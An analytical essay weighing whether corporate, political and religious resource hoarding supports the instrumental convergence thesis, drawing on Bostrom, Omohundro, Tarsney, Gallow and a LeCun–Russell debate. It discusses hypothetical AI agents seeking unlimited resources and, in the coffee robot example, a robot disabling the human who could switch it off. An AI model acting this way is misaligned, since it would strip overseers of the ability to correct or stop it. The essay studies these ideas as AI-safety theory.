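# Resource hoarding by human institutions as evidence on instrumental convergence

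## What the instrumental convergence thesis says and how hoarding could test it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different aims will tend to seek the same means. A charity and a drug cartel, for example, both do better with money and some protection from their enemies. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea to argue that an advanced AI system might gather resources and resist shutdown almost regardless of the task its designers gave it. The argument is mainly about systems far more capable than any person, so direct evidence is scarce. Some writers have therefore looked for evidence in people and the organisations they run, because these are the capable agents with the longest record.

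That record contains a good deal of hoarding. Companies keep large cash piles for years, politicians retire with unspent campaign money, and many people die with savings they never touched. There are three competing readings of these facts. The first is that people and organisations accumulate resources because resources serve almost any goal, much as the thesis predicts. The second is that hoarding comes from evolved human drives and badly set incentives, so it is weak evidence about agents built differently. The third is that most people and organisations stop accumulating once they have enough, which would count against the stronger versions of the thesis.

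### Bostrom's statement of the thesis

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. For a couple saving to buy a house, the life they expect to lead there is the final goal (or close to it) and the savings are instrumental. Money is the usual example of an instrumental goal, but a person can come to want it for its own sake, which complicates any test that uses money.

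The standard statement of the thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophy paper about the motives of hypothetical machines much more intelligent than people. Bostrom claims that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. If the inference holds, an observer can predict some of what an agent is likely to pursue without knowing its final goal. This matters to Bostrom because he also thinks that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

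Bostrom credits the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about "basic drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. People fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, and we wouldn't call that a drive. This distinction matters for hoarding. The thesis describes people who save because it makes sense, not people who save out of fear of poverty, even though both may have the same bank balance.

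### Three claims inside the thesis

Bostrom's sentence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates those two claims and adds a much stronger one, which he thinks the argument for AI catastrophe requires:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
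- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit fails whenever an agent would have to give up more to get a thing than the thing is worth to it. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and he might fail anyway. Thorstad adds that agents have several goals at once, which is why he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

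Human hoarding bears mainly on Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents do. It adds little to the case for Goal Realization, since few people doubt that money helps with most goals, and Gallow points out that some definitions of "power" already imply that it is useful. Hoarding also can't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A company with a few billion dollars it does not need is nowhere near disempowering anybody, and no number of such companies would show that agents tend to pursue power to that point.

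The historical record might count against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, even if it cannot establish it. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues roughly that if powerful agents with differing values had a standing reason to take over the world by force, history would contain far more violent attempts than it does. This seems right as an objection to the crude claim that differing values and power are enough to give agents such a reason. It has less force against Bostrom's version, because Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and nearly all humans have been in that position.

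Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar limit. He defines power as the ability to influence which outcomes come about. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He imagines an agent with randomly drawn final goals that must choose between two situations, one of which ranks higher on some scale, such as power. The scale is "weakly" convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one, "strictly" convergent if it is more likely to, and "absolutely" convergent if it will do so with probability 1. Under the generous assumption that more money would improve an agent's prospects whatever its goals, any agent with preferences at all would choose to have more.

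Most real choices are less clear-cut, because they close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no scale of this kind can rank every pair of situations, so the thesis makes no prediction about some choices. He concludes that it may predict relatively little in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope to get close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out, for instance, a quiet private life. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Studies of people therefore test the thesis in the setting where its predictions are weakest.

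### How much is enough

To call a holding a hoard, an observer needs some idea of how much the holder could sensibly keep. Economists have worked this out most fully for company cash. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999), in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings*, compare the cost and benefit of holding an extra dollar. The cost is that the dollar earns less than it could elsewhere, and in their simplest model this cost is the same however much cash the firm already has. The benefit is that the firm is less likely to run short and have to cut investment or dividends, sell assets or raise money on poor terms. This benefit shrinks as the firm holds more cash, and the best amount to hold is the one at which the cost and benefit of an extra dollar are equal.

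The same rule applies to a household or a government agency. It gives the prudent reserve, the amount at which the cost of keeping one more unit equals the expected loss that the unit prevents.

Take an organisation whose need for cash next year could be anything between 0 and 100 million dollars, with every amount equally likely. Each dollar it holds costs 2 cents over the year, whether or not the need arises. Each dollar it turns out to lack costs 20 cents. If it already holds $Q$ million, one more dollar costs 2 cents for certain and saves 20 cents only if the need exceeds $Q$, which has probability $1 - Q/100$. The costs balance when

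$$0.20 \times \left(1 - \frac{Q}{100}\right) = 0.02$$

which gives $Q = 90$. The prudent reserve is 90 million dollars, although the average need is only 50 million.

A critic who looked at this organisation's accounts would probably accuse it of hoarding. In nine years out of ten some of the money would lie unused, and on average 40.5 million of it would be left over. But cutting the reserve to 50 million would be a mistake. The organisation would then pay 1 million a year to hold the money and lose a further 2.5 million, on average, through shortfalls. At 90 million the corresponding figures are 1.8 million and 0.1 million, so the larger reserve costs 1.9 million a year in all against 3.5 million for the smaller one. Idle money is not always excess. (The reasoning is old. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth used a version of it to work out how much cash a bank should keep against withdrawals.)

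An agent's excess holding is whatever it holds above its prudent reserve and has no planned use for. If the organisation held 130 million and had to pay for a 40 million building next year, on top of its uncertain needs, it would have no excess holding. Without the building, its excess holding would be 40 million.

In practice the line between a prudent reserve and an excessive one is hard to find, mainly because it depends on how much a missing dollar would cost the organisation, which outsiders rarely know. If a missing dollar cost this organisation 5 cents instead of 20, the prudent reserve would fall to 60 million, and a third of the 90 million would be excess. If it cost 40 cents, the reserve would rise to 95 million. The calculation also leaves out option value, the worth of being able to respond later to needs or chances that nobody can yet foresee. Option value is real, but outsiders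 can't easily check it, and any hoarder can use it as a respectable excuse. Small overshoots are also uninformative because they cost so little. Holding 100 million instead of 90 million would cost this organisation only 0.1 million more a year.

The test must also allow for plain error. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, ran two experiments on a stocking problem with the same structure. A seller must order goods before knowing the demand, loses sales if the order is too small, and has stock left over if it is too large. Subjects ordered too few of the high-profit products and too many of the low-profit ones. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, reproduced this result in full with university students. They report that the best order is large enough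 to cover demand 75% of the time for the high-profit product and 25% of the time for the low-profit one.

In the cash example the matching figure is 90%, so a treasurer with the same bias would hold too little. Where shortfalls cost little, the same treasurer would hold too much, even without any fondness for money. Finance departments may not make the same errors as students, but the experiments are a reason not to treat every departure from the prudent reserve as evidence of what the holder wants.

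### The trouble with useless hoards

The most striking hoards are poor direct evidence for the thesis. According to the thesis, agents gather resources because resources help them achieve their goals. If more money would not help a holder achieve anything, the holder has no instrumental reason to keep it, and has a reason to let it go because keeping it costs something. So the more pointless a hoard is, the less directly it supports the thesis and the more it needs some other explanation.

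A hoard may be useless to an organisation but useful to the people who run it. Economists call it an agency problem when people who control resources gain from uses that do not serve those they act for. Opler and colleagues note that managers have a stronger preference for cash than shareholders do, because cash lowers the firm's risk and increases the managers' own discretion. Excess cash of this kind is bad evidence that companies pursue resources to serve the company's goals, though it may be decent evidence that managers pursue resources to serve their own. Whether the hoard supports Goal Pursuit depends on whether the company or its managers count as the agent, and writers who cite corporate cash piles in this debate need to say which they mean.

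Another is that resources are rarely completely useless. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there really are 32, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. Human holders usually do have something better to do with idle money, because it could earn more elsewhere or buy something else they want, so very small benefits don't justify holding it.

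A useless hoard could still support the thesis indirectly. The holder may have first wanted money as a means, then kept accumulating it out of habit after the original reason was gone, so that the hoard is left over from an instrumental goal. The size of the hoard cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the holder's history.

The best direct evidence for Goal Pursuit would therefore be large holdings that are useful to the holder, but these are the ones that look like ordinary prudence.

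### How far a hoard should change anyone's mind

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that Goal Pursuit has a 50% chance of being true. They judge that hoarding of the sort they have observed would turn up with probability 0.9 if it is true, and with probability 0.8 if it is false, since inherited drives, bad incentives and simple caution would produce plenty of hoards anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and their new probability is

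$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

The hoarding has shifted their confidence in the thesis by about three percentage points. The numbers are invented, but I think most of the disagreement about the human record is over the second one, the probability of hoarding without instrumental convergence. A person who puts it at 0.3 should go from 50% to 75% on the same observation.

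*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives a rough scale for such ratios. Those between 1 and 3 are "not worth more than a bare mention", and only those above 20 count as strong evidence. If each observation has a ratio of 1.125, it would take ten independent observations to pass 3 and twenty-six to pass 20. But observations of human institutions are far from independent. A thousand companies in one country share tax rules, lenders and a managerial culture, so their cash piles may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent observations. Survivorship also distorts the sample, because companies that kept too little and failed are no longer there to count.

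With the same invented numbers, restraint is more informative than hoarding. The probability that an organisation able to hoard does not is 0.1 if Goal Pursuit is true and 0.2 if it is false, so observing restraint should take the same person from 50% to 33%. But Tarsney's result weakens the evidence in both directions. If convergence predicts little about agents constrained by rivals and costs, then hoarding is about equally probable whether or not the thesis is true, and the ratio stays close to 1 whatever the organisation does.

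### Observations that would separate the readings

More useful evidence would come from observations on which the three readings disagree.

| Observation | If holders accumulate because resources serve their goals | If drives and bad incentives cause hoarding | If most holders stop at enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do holdings follow usefulness? | Yes, they rise with risk and with the cost of running short | Only loosely; they follow what the people in control feel or gain | Yes, up to the prudent reserve |
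| Do they stop at enough? | Only where one more unit costs more than it could bring | Often not, even when the extra is useless | Usually |
| Do they appear across unlike goals? | Yes | Yes, wherever people with the same drives or incentives are in charge | Reserves do; excess holdings are uncommon |

The best test for separating instrumental reasons from drives or incentives is probably whether institutions hold more when holding is more useful to them. The model in Opler and colleagues predicts that firms should hold more cash if their cash flows are unpredictable or if they find it expensive to raise money outside, and less if they can easily sell assets or trim a dividend. Cash that piles up merely because profits were good and nobody paid them out would fit badly with these predictions. A change in the rules about who may keep leftover money would provide even stronger evidence, if the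 organisation's needs stayed the same. If holdings changed with the rule, that would point to incentives.

Stopping is harder to interpret because some goals are satiable. A limited amount of resources can meet them in full, so an agent may stop without being any less rational. Tarsney distinguishes an "easy to please" agent, which finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible and mainly wants protection against a few terrible ones, from a "hard to please" agent, which mainly wants to raise the chance of a few excellent ones. A finite reserve would often satisfy the first, while the second might have reason to keep accumulating. Frequent stopping would therefore be compatible with a modest form of Goal Pursuit, but it would count against the idea that almost any goal leads to unlimited accumulation.

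Hoarding by organisations with very different goals is weaker evidence of convergence than it first appears, because humans run all of them. Although the organisations' goals differ widely, as the thesis requires, Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among possible minds. A shared human inheritance would lead churches, political parties and oil companies alike to hoard, but it would not obviously make each organisation's holdings match its own needs. An animal shelter and an oil company that each held money in proportion to their own risks would therefore be better evidence for the thesis than two that simply held a lot.

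## The view that capable agents accumulate because resources serve almost any goal

On the first reading of the human record, accumulating resources is a sensible step towards almost any goal, for machines as well as people. The argument goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which starts from the premise that anything an agent does, including thinking, physically requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Omohundro continues, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, takes its central example from that sentence.

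### Why a chess robot would want money

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It could use more computing power to search for moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Its goal gives no weight to other people's property, so it has no reason to prefer earning the money to robbing a bank, except that the robbery might fail. It would also want resources sooner rather than later, because it could use them for longer and nobody else could take them first.

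In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk on the original paper, Omohundro (2009) explains why he expects powerful systems to reason this consistently. An agent that would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis can travel in circles until it runs out of money. Rivals can profit from such flaws, so markets and natural selection push agents to correct them, but only the ones some competitor is already exploiting. A machine that could redesign itself would have reason to look for all of them. If this is right, people should fit the theory only roughly, and some pointless hoarding doesn't count against it. That also makes the theory harder to test on people.

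An agent like the chess robot would acquire many resources, but it wouldn't hoard them in the usual sense. Omohundro expects it to divide its resources so that one more unit would do equal good wherever it went. The robot would spend its savings on a faster processor if that would win it more games, and would keep cash only while it expected a later use to be worth more than any present one. Arbital similarly argues that if designers gave a paperclip-maximizing machine a separate desire for resources, it might hold on to metal that it should have made into paperclips.

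A plan can achieve a goal without being the best way to achieve it. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket, when a $400 ticket would do just as well. To show that most agents will gather resources, a defender of the view has to argue that no plan without gathering them would do better. That claim is often false for a narrow plan, such as mining with pickaxes, but it is plausible for gathering resources in general, because few goals seem to be best achieved by gathering none.

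Arbital also says that an agent would use every joule of energy it could reach if, for any plan it considers, there is a better plan that uses one joule more. Goals that sound modest can meet this condition. A machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed could build a fortress around the button, store energy for repairs, and then use up another star to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. An agent would not meet the condition if its designers had given it a penalty for side effects and a goal it could complete with limited effort in a limited region.

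The Arbital entry describes agents whose goals don't favour gathering resources as a small minority of possible agents. To make this precise, it suggests taking all the short computer programs that could serve as goals and asking whether at least 90% of them favour gathering resources. But it relies on intuition for the answer, and human goals are not a random sample of those programs anyway.

### Why an agent without rivals might never stop

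Bostrom begins his discussion of resources with people, who he says usually seek far more than their biological needs require, partly for comfort and convenience. He attributes much of this accumulation to social aims, such as gaining status, mates, friends and influence. He thinks people perhaps less often accumulate resources for altruistic reasons or for expensive aims unrelated to their social position.

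Rich people's accumulation of money is weaker evidence for convergence if most of them want it for status, because they are then agents with similar goals choosing the same means. Less common cases, in which people want money for quite different goals, are better evidence. For example, a person who wants to pay for malaria nets and a person who wants to build a private observatory both need to save money first.

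Bostrom argues that even a machine with no society to impress would want far more than the computing power needed to run its own mind and a virtual world. The value of resources depends on the technology for using them, and a mature technology could turn matter and energy into faster thinking, longer life, backups, defences or whole new civilisations. It would also make resources easy to acquire. Building and launching a single self-copying probe would be enough to open up much of the observable universe, if nobody else lived there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to work out better ways of running it and to build stronger defences around it.

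Impatience wouldn't stop such an agent either. Suppose it values anything it gets a year from now at 95% of the same thing today. If it launches a probe in year $t$, the launch costs $c$ and brings in resources worth $b$, both at that year's values. Seen from today, the launch is worth

$$0.95^t \times (b - c)$$

which shrinks every year but never turns negative as long as $b$ is greater than $c$.

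The argument applies even to Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted or that one is defective, and that each round of checks finds and corrects nine-tenths of the remaining errors. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking and keeps gathering the resources it needs to check.

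The agent would eventually stop acquiring resources if each round had any fixed drawback, however small. If each round added a 0.01 percentage point risk of ruining the paperclips, the agent would stop after two rounds. This is why Bostrom requires that acquiring more should have "no relevant cost" to the agent.

An agent's goal determines which downsides matter to it. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips doesn't mind wasting its own time or other people's electricity, because the only downside it recognizes is a threat to the paperclips. People always want other things as well, so a single-minded machine can meet the condition much more easily than a person or a company can.

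An agent will accumulate without limit only if it has a use for every extra unit and each unit costs less than that use is worth. The organisation in the earlier cash example might need anything up to 100 million dollars. Even if holding cash cost nothing, its prudent reserve would rise only from 90 million to 100 million, because it could never need more. The paperclip agent keeps accumulating only because Bostrom gives it a doubt that no number of checks can remove.

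Bostrom thinks that a machine without rivals could have reason to accumulate resources under an extremely wide range of goals. He makes an exception for agents that lack the technology to gather resources with little effort or to turn them into something useful, which includes every company, church and government so far.

### Who would choose more power

Tarsney replaces these examples with proofs. His agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed set of outcomes. Each strategy gives every outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. His only assumption about its goals is that it prefers some outcomes to others, and he doesn't assume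 which.

Suppose a firm will send an employee to Paris, Rome or Oslo, but she must first join one of two departments. An observer who doesn't know which city she prefers tries to predict which department she will choose.

Suppose one department lets its staff choose between Paris and Rome, and the other lets them choose any of the three. The larger menu includes everything on the smaller one. If she likes Oslo best, she will join the department with the larger menu. If she likes Paris or Rome best, the departments are equally good and she may as well toss a coin. Each city is equally likely to be her favourite, so the chance that she joins the department with the larger menu is

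$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Tarsney's Proposition 1 generalises this. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the first, but not certain to.

Proposition 2 covers positions that are better whatever the agent wants. Suppose each department asks the employee to name a city. The first gives her a 40% chance of that city and a 30% chance of each of the others, while the second gives her 60% and 20%. The second department is better whichever city she prefers, so she will certainly join it unless she doesn't care at all where she lives. Money would bring this kind of power under the generous assumption mentioned earlier, and Tarsney suggests that energy and computing power may work the same way.

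For Proposition 3, Tarsney tries a looser definition of power that considers how wide the range is but not which outcomes it favours. Suppose one department offers a single lottery, with a half chance of Paris, a third of Rome and a sixth of Oslo. Another department offers a choice between two lotteries. The first gives a third to Paris, a half to Rome and a sixth to Oslo, and the second gives a sixth to Paris, two-thirds to Rome and a sixth to Oslo. Swapping the names of Paris and Rome would turn the single lottery into the first of these two, so the department with the choice gives more power in this looser sense. But anyone who prefers Paris to Rome will take the single lottery, and anyone who prefers Rome will join the other department, so an observer can't predict the choice with better than even odds. Here Tarsney can prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more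 powerful position as the other.

Many pairs of positions fit none of these patterns. Suppose one department lets the employee veto one of three cities and then assigns her one of the other two with equal probability, while a second department gives her a 60% chance of the city she names and a 20% chance of each of the others. The table shows what each offer is worth to two possible employees, if a city they like is worth 1 and a city they dislike is worth 0. The last column adds a department that lets her choose freely.

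| | Veto one city | 60% chance of a named city | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one city, likes the other two | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Likes one city, dislikes the other two | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

An employee who dreads one city should take the veto, and an employee who longs for one city should take the 60% chance. An observer who doesn't know the employee's preferences can't say which offer is more attractive, and calling one "more powerful" wouldn't help. Tarsney's proof that no scale can rank every pair of situations uses this pair of offers, extended to any number of outcomes.

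The last column shows why prediction improves near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both employees find free choice at least as good as anything else. The one who longs for a single city would accept up to a 40% risk of losing it altogether for a free choice. The one who dreads a city would accept no risk, since the veto already gives her everything she wants. Tarsney allows for people like her, as he expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very desirable or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large.

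These results all concern agents who can get more resources, whereas hoarding means keeping resources instead of spending them. If a company keeps 10 million dollars instead of building a warehouse, it gives up what the warehouse would have earned this year, but if it builds the warehouse, it gives up whatever else it might have done with the money. Neither choice leaves open every option that the other does, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. They support the claim that almost anyone would accept free money, but not the claim that the recipient would keep it unspent.

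### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Gallow objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without any downside, then more of it would of course be useful, but so would birthday candles if they had no downside. That wouldn't justify inferring that advanced AI systems will seek out candles. If "power" means having more options, the claim that it is useful is no longer trivial, but it may be false, because more options take longer to consider, and having more choice than other people can make them resentful.

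Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not tautologies, and that his definition, unlike the one Gallow criticises, makes no reference to the ends an agent has. He also thinks the results have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers more power will give something up to get it. For example, an employee who wants to go to Oslo would leave the department that offers a 40% chance of it for the one that offers 60%, even if the move carried an almost one in three risk of losing any chance of Oslo.

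The results also cover several goals that Bostrom and Omohundro listed separately. Staying alive gives an agent more power, because death leaves it with a single lottery, and it could get roughly the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

This seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality. It works less well against Gallow's own model, in which an agent may care about how it reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The employee might want to live in Oslo, but not if she had to flatter a department head to get there. Getting to Oslo by flattery and getting there on merit are then different outcomes, so no department's offers include another's, and Propositions 1 and 2 never apply.

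Gallow proves that if an agent's desires are random in this sense, it is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. With three or more acts, he finds a mild bias towards those that leave less to chance. In one illustration, the agent's probabilities of preferring each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft, Gallow finds that an agent making a series of choices is biased towards acts that leave it more choices later, which sounds somewhat like saving. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and the two biases conflict when the agent could seek power. There are more plans that seek power, because an early gain in power opens up more later choices, but each of them leaves more to chance. Gallow says he has no idea which bias will win in a particular decision. Cappelen,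 Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise think the strength of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They add that an agent can want power without being willing to do anything to get it. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, for example, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

People probably fall between the two models. They care how they get things. Thorstad observes that most of us sometimes pursue money, many fewer pursue great power at significant expense to others, and very few want to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. But few people care so much about the means that they are indifferent to an honest pay rise. Tarsney's model is probably the better guide when the ways of getting richer are easy and respectable. Gallow's becomes more relevant as the means become harder or more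 objectionable.

### The case from history

Defenders of this view can also point to movements and institutions that shared little except an interest in control. The Jacobins wanted a virtuous republic, the Bolsheviks wanted socialism, and the Iranian revolutionaries who prevailed after 1979 wanted an Islamic state. All three moved to secure the armed forces, remove rival centres of power, and take charge of the press, the schools and the courts. Fidel Castro's movement in Cuba and the Chinese Communist Party did much the same.

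Religious bodies have sought worldly power to serve spiritual aims. In the Investiture Controversy of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, popes and emperors fought over who could appoint bishops, largely because bishops controlled land, courts and taxes. The Jesuits, whose purpose was to defend and spread Catholic doctrine, built elite schools and supplied confessors to the kings of France and Spain.

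Regulators that ask for wider inspection powers and more data look like a third example, although some cases are weaker than they appear. The US Department of Homeland Security was a response to the attacks of September 2001, and it handles immigration enforcement, airport security and disaster relief as well as counterterrorism. This breadth shows little about what the department sought, because Congress assigned it those functions in 2002, when it created the department by merging all or part of 22 existing agencies.

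The better cases support part of the thesis. The popes sought the appointments that carried land and courts with them, not power in general, and the revolutionaries first went after the institutions that could have stopped them. Both groups sought what would have been useful to them, as this view predicts.

The cases are very weak evidence of how often agents behave like this, though, because anyone compiling such a list would choose them for their outcome. Suppose that historians could identify 200 movements that wanted to change their societies. A writer could easily find five that tried to take control of the state whether 40 had tried or 180 had, so finding five hardly changes the odds that such behaviour is normal rather than rare.

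The category of revolutionary movements makes this problem worse, because we call a movement revolutionary only if it tries to overthrow a government, which already involves seeking power. A group that pursued land reform through petitions, cooperatives or a settlement of its own would not be counted. The movements that are counted also have less varied aims than they seem to, since each wanted to remake a whole society, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without controlling the state. The cases are not independent either, since the Chinese Communists learned some of their methods from the Bolsheviks, who had studied the Jacobins. Survivorship also biases the sample, because movements that left the army in hostile hands often didn't last long enough to become famous.

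To get a fair sample, a researcher would choose institutions by their founding aims. The sample might include every movement founded in certain countries over a certain period to redistribute land, every religious community founded to live by a particular rule, and every agency that a legislature created to regulate an industry. The researcher would have to fix the list before finding out what each institution went on to seek, and keep the ones that failed or dissolved. The list would then include the Amish, who mostly avoid public office, as well as the Jesuits. It would also include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares, supported deregulation in the late 1970s and closed at the end of 1984.

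The researcher would also need a rule for deciding what counts as seeking resources, and some cases would be hard to classify under any rule. The early Franciscans vowed to own nothing, individually or as an order. But they still needed churches, houses and books, and for much of the thirteenth century they used property that the papacy legally owned. A sceptic of the thesis could count them as an order that gave up wealth on principle, while a defender could reply that even people whose aim forbade owning property had to find a way to use it.

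## The view that hoarding comes from evolved drives and badly set incentives

People may also accumulate resources for reasons that have little to do with what the resources can achieve. A miser may be acting on a drive inherited from ancestors who often went hungry. A chief executive may keep spare cash in the company because bigger companies pay their chief executives more. An artificial agent need not have such drives or incentives, so if they explain most human hoarding, that hoarding is poor evidence about how artificial agents will behave.

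### Intelligence without the wish to dominate

The best-known psychological version of this view is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history, when clever primates could use their intelligence to rise in the group and leave more offspring. In their view, intelligence is a means to a goal, as horns are, and does not itself create a wish to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems did not go through that process, so Zador and LeCun expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

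Proponents of this view cite other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without seeking dominance, but they don't count against the idea that animals seek dominance where it is useful, because the elephants that fight are the ones that stand to gain. LeCun came close to saying this in a 2024 interview with TIME, when he said that orangutans lack a drive to dominate because it would be useless to them. Natural selection seems to have produced the drive where it is useful, much as a planner would.

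Zador and LeCun write about dominance and say little about money. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends the argument to competition for resources. An organism needs a constant supply of energy and materials to keep rebuilding itself, and dies if the supply stops. Animals have therefore evolved quick internal tests that stand in for the slow test of survival. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before it finds out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen argues that language models have no such needs and take their goals from users' prompts, although they also absorb human values from text.

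The same mechanism could explain useless hoards. A harmless berry can still taste bitter, and a person whose ancestors survived winters on stored food might feel uneasy about a low bank balance even if she has a good pension.

An inherited appetite for resources is some evidence that resources are useful, since it would not have spread unless storing them usually helped our ancestors reproduce. But reproduction is a single goal, so the fact that billions of people share this appetite adds little to the case that resources serve a wide range of goals.

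### Whether clever people seek power

LeCun also argued in TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023) that the most intelligent people are not the ones who want to be leaders, and that the opposite is mostly true.

Swedish data contradict the stronger half of that claim. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) combined a nearly complete sample of the male chief executives of Swedish companies with measurements of their height, cognitive ability and noncognitive ability (traits such as persistence and emotional stability) at age 18. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on the three combined. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) found that Swedish municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter than the population. The very smartest people may still rarely seek power, since many people score higher than someone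 in the top 5%.

Both studies measure who gets power, not who wants it. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the smartest people don't think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. That would support LeCun's observation but not his explanation. Someone who turns the job down for this reason may want influence as much as anyone, but has decided that the job isn't worth it, as Gallow did about becoming a billionaire.

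The interviewer from TIME objected that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power. This matters more for hoarding than any link between that urge and intelligence, because the people in charge decide what an institution keeps. If those who most want control tend to rise, institutions will hoard more than an average group of people would, and their hoards will reflect the desires of a small minority.

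### The coffee robot

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, several AI researchers argued about it in the comments, which a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, but the robot has a button that switches off the human first. If the chance of an interruption is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it leaves the button alone and every time when it presses it. It will therefore press the button, even if the chance were only one in a million. Russell argued that the robot needs no survival instinct or desire for power to behave like this.

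Zador replied that killing people is risky, because other people will retaliate. If pressing the button gave those people a 2% chance of stopping the robot, the robot would do better to accept the 1% risk of an interruption. Russell answered that changing the problem he had set does not make his solution wrong. He was right, but Zador's version is closer to the situation of human institutions, which nearly always face someone who could retaliate.

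LeCun replied that the robot has no more reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He added that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of its objective, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win. He did not dispute in these replies that the robot has a reason to protect itself while it works. Russell responded that Facebook had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which was to maximise clicks. LeCun thought this unremarkable because the company had seen the harm and changed the objective.

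Yoshua Bengio concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can give machines the right values. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. By this point the participants had largely stopped discussing evolution.

LeCun also wrote that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, and that orangutans would otherwise try to dominate. If he is right, most large hoards probably come from hardwired drives. But orangutans are a poor example, because on his own account they have nothing to gain from dominance and so no instrumental reason to seek it. He also relies on instrumental goals elsewhere in the exchange, when he explains that laws discourage theft by giving people a punishment to avoid.

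In 2025, LeCun also recommended hardwiring empathy and submission to humans into AI systems as the equivalent of instincts, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. This view is more cautious than the article's because it no longer relies only on the absence of evolved drives.

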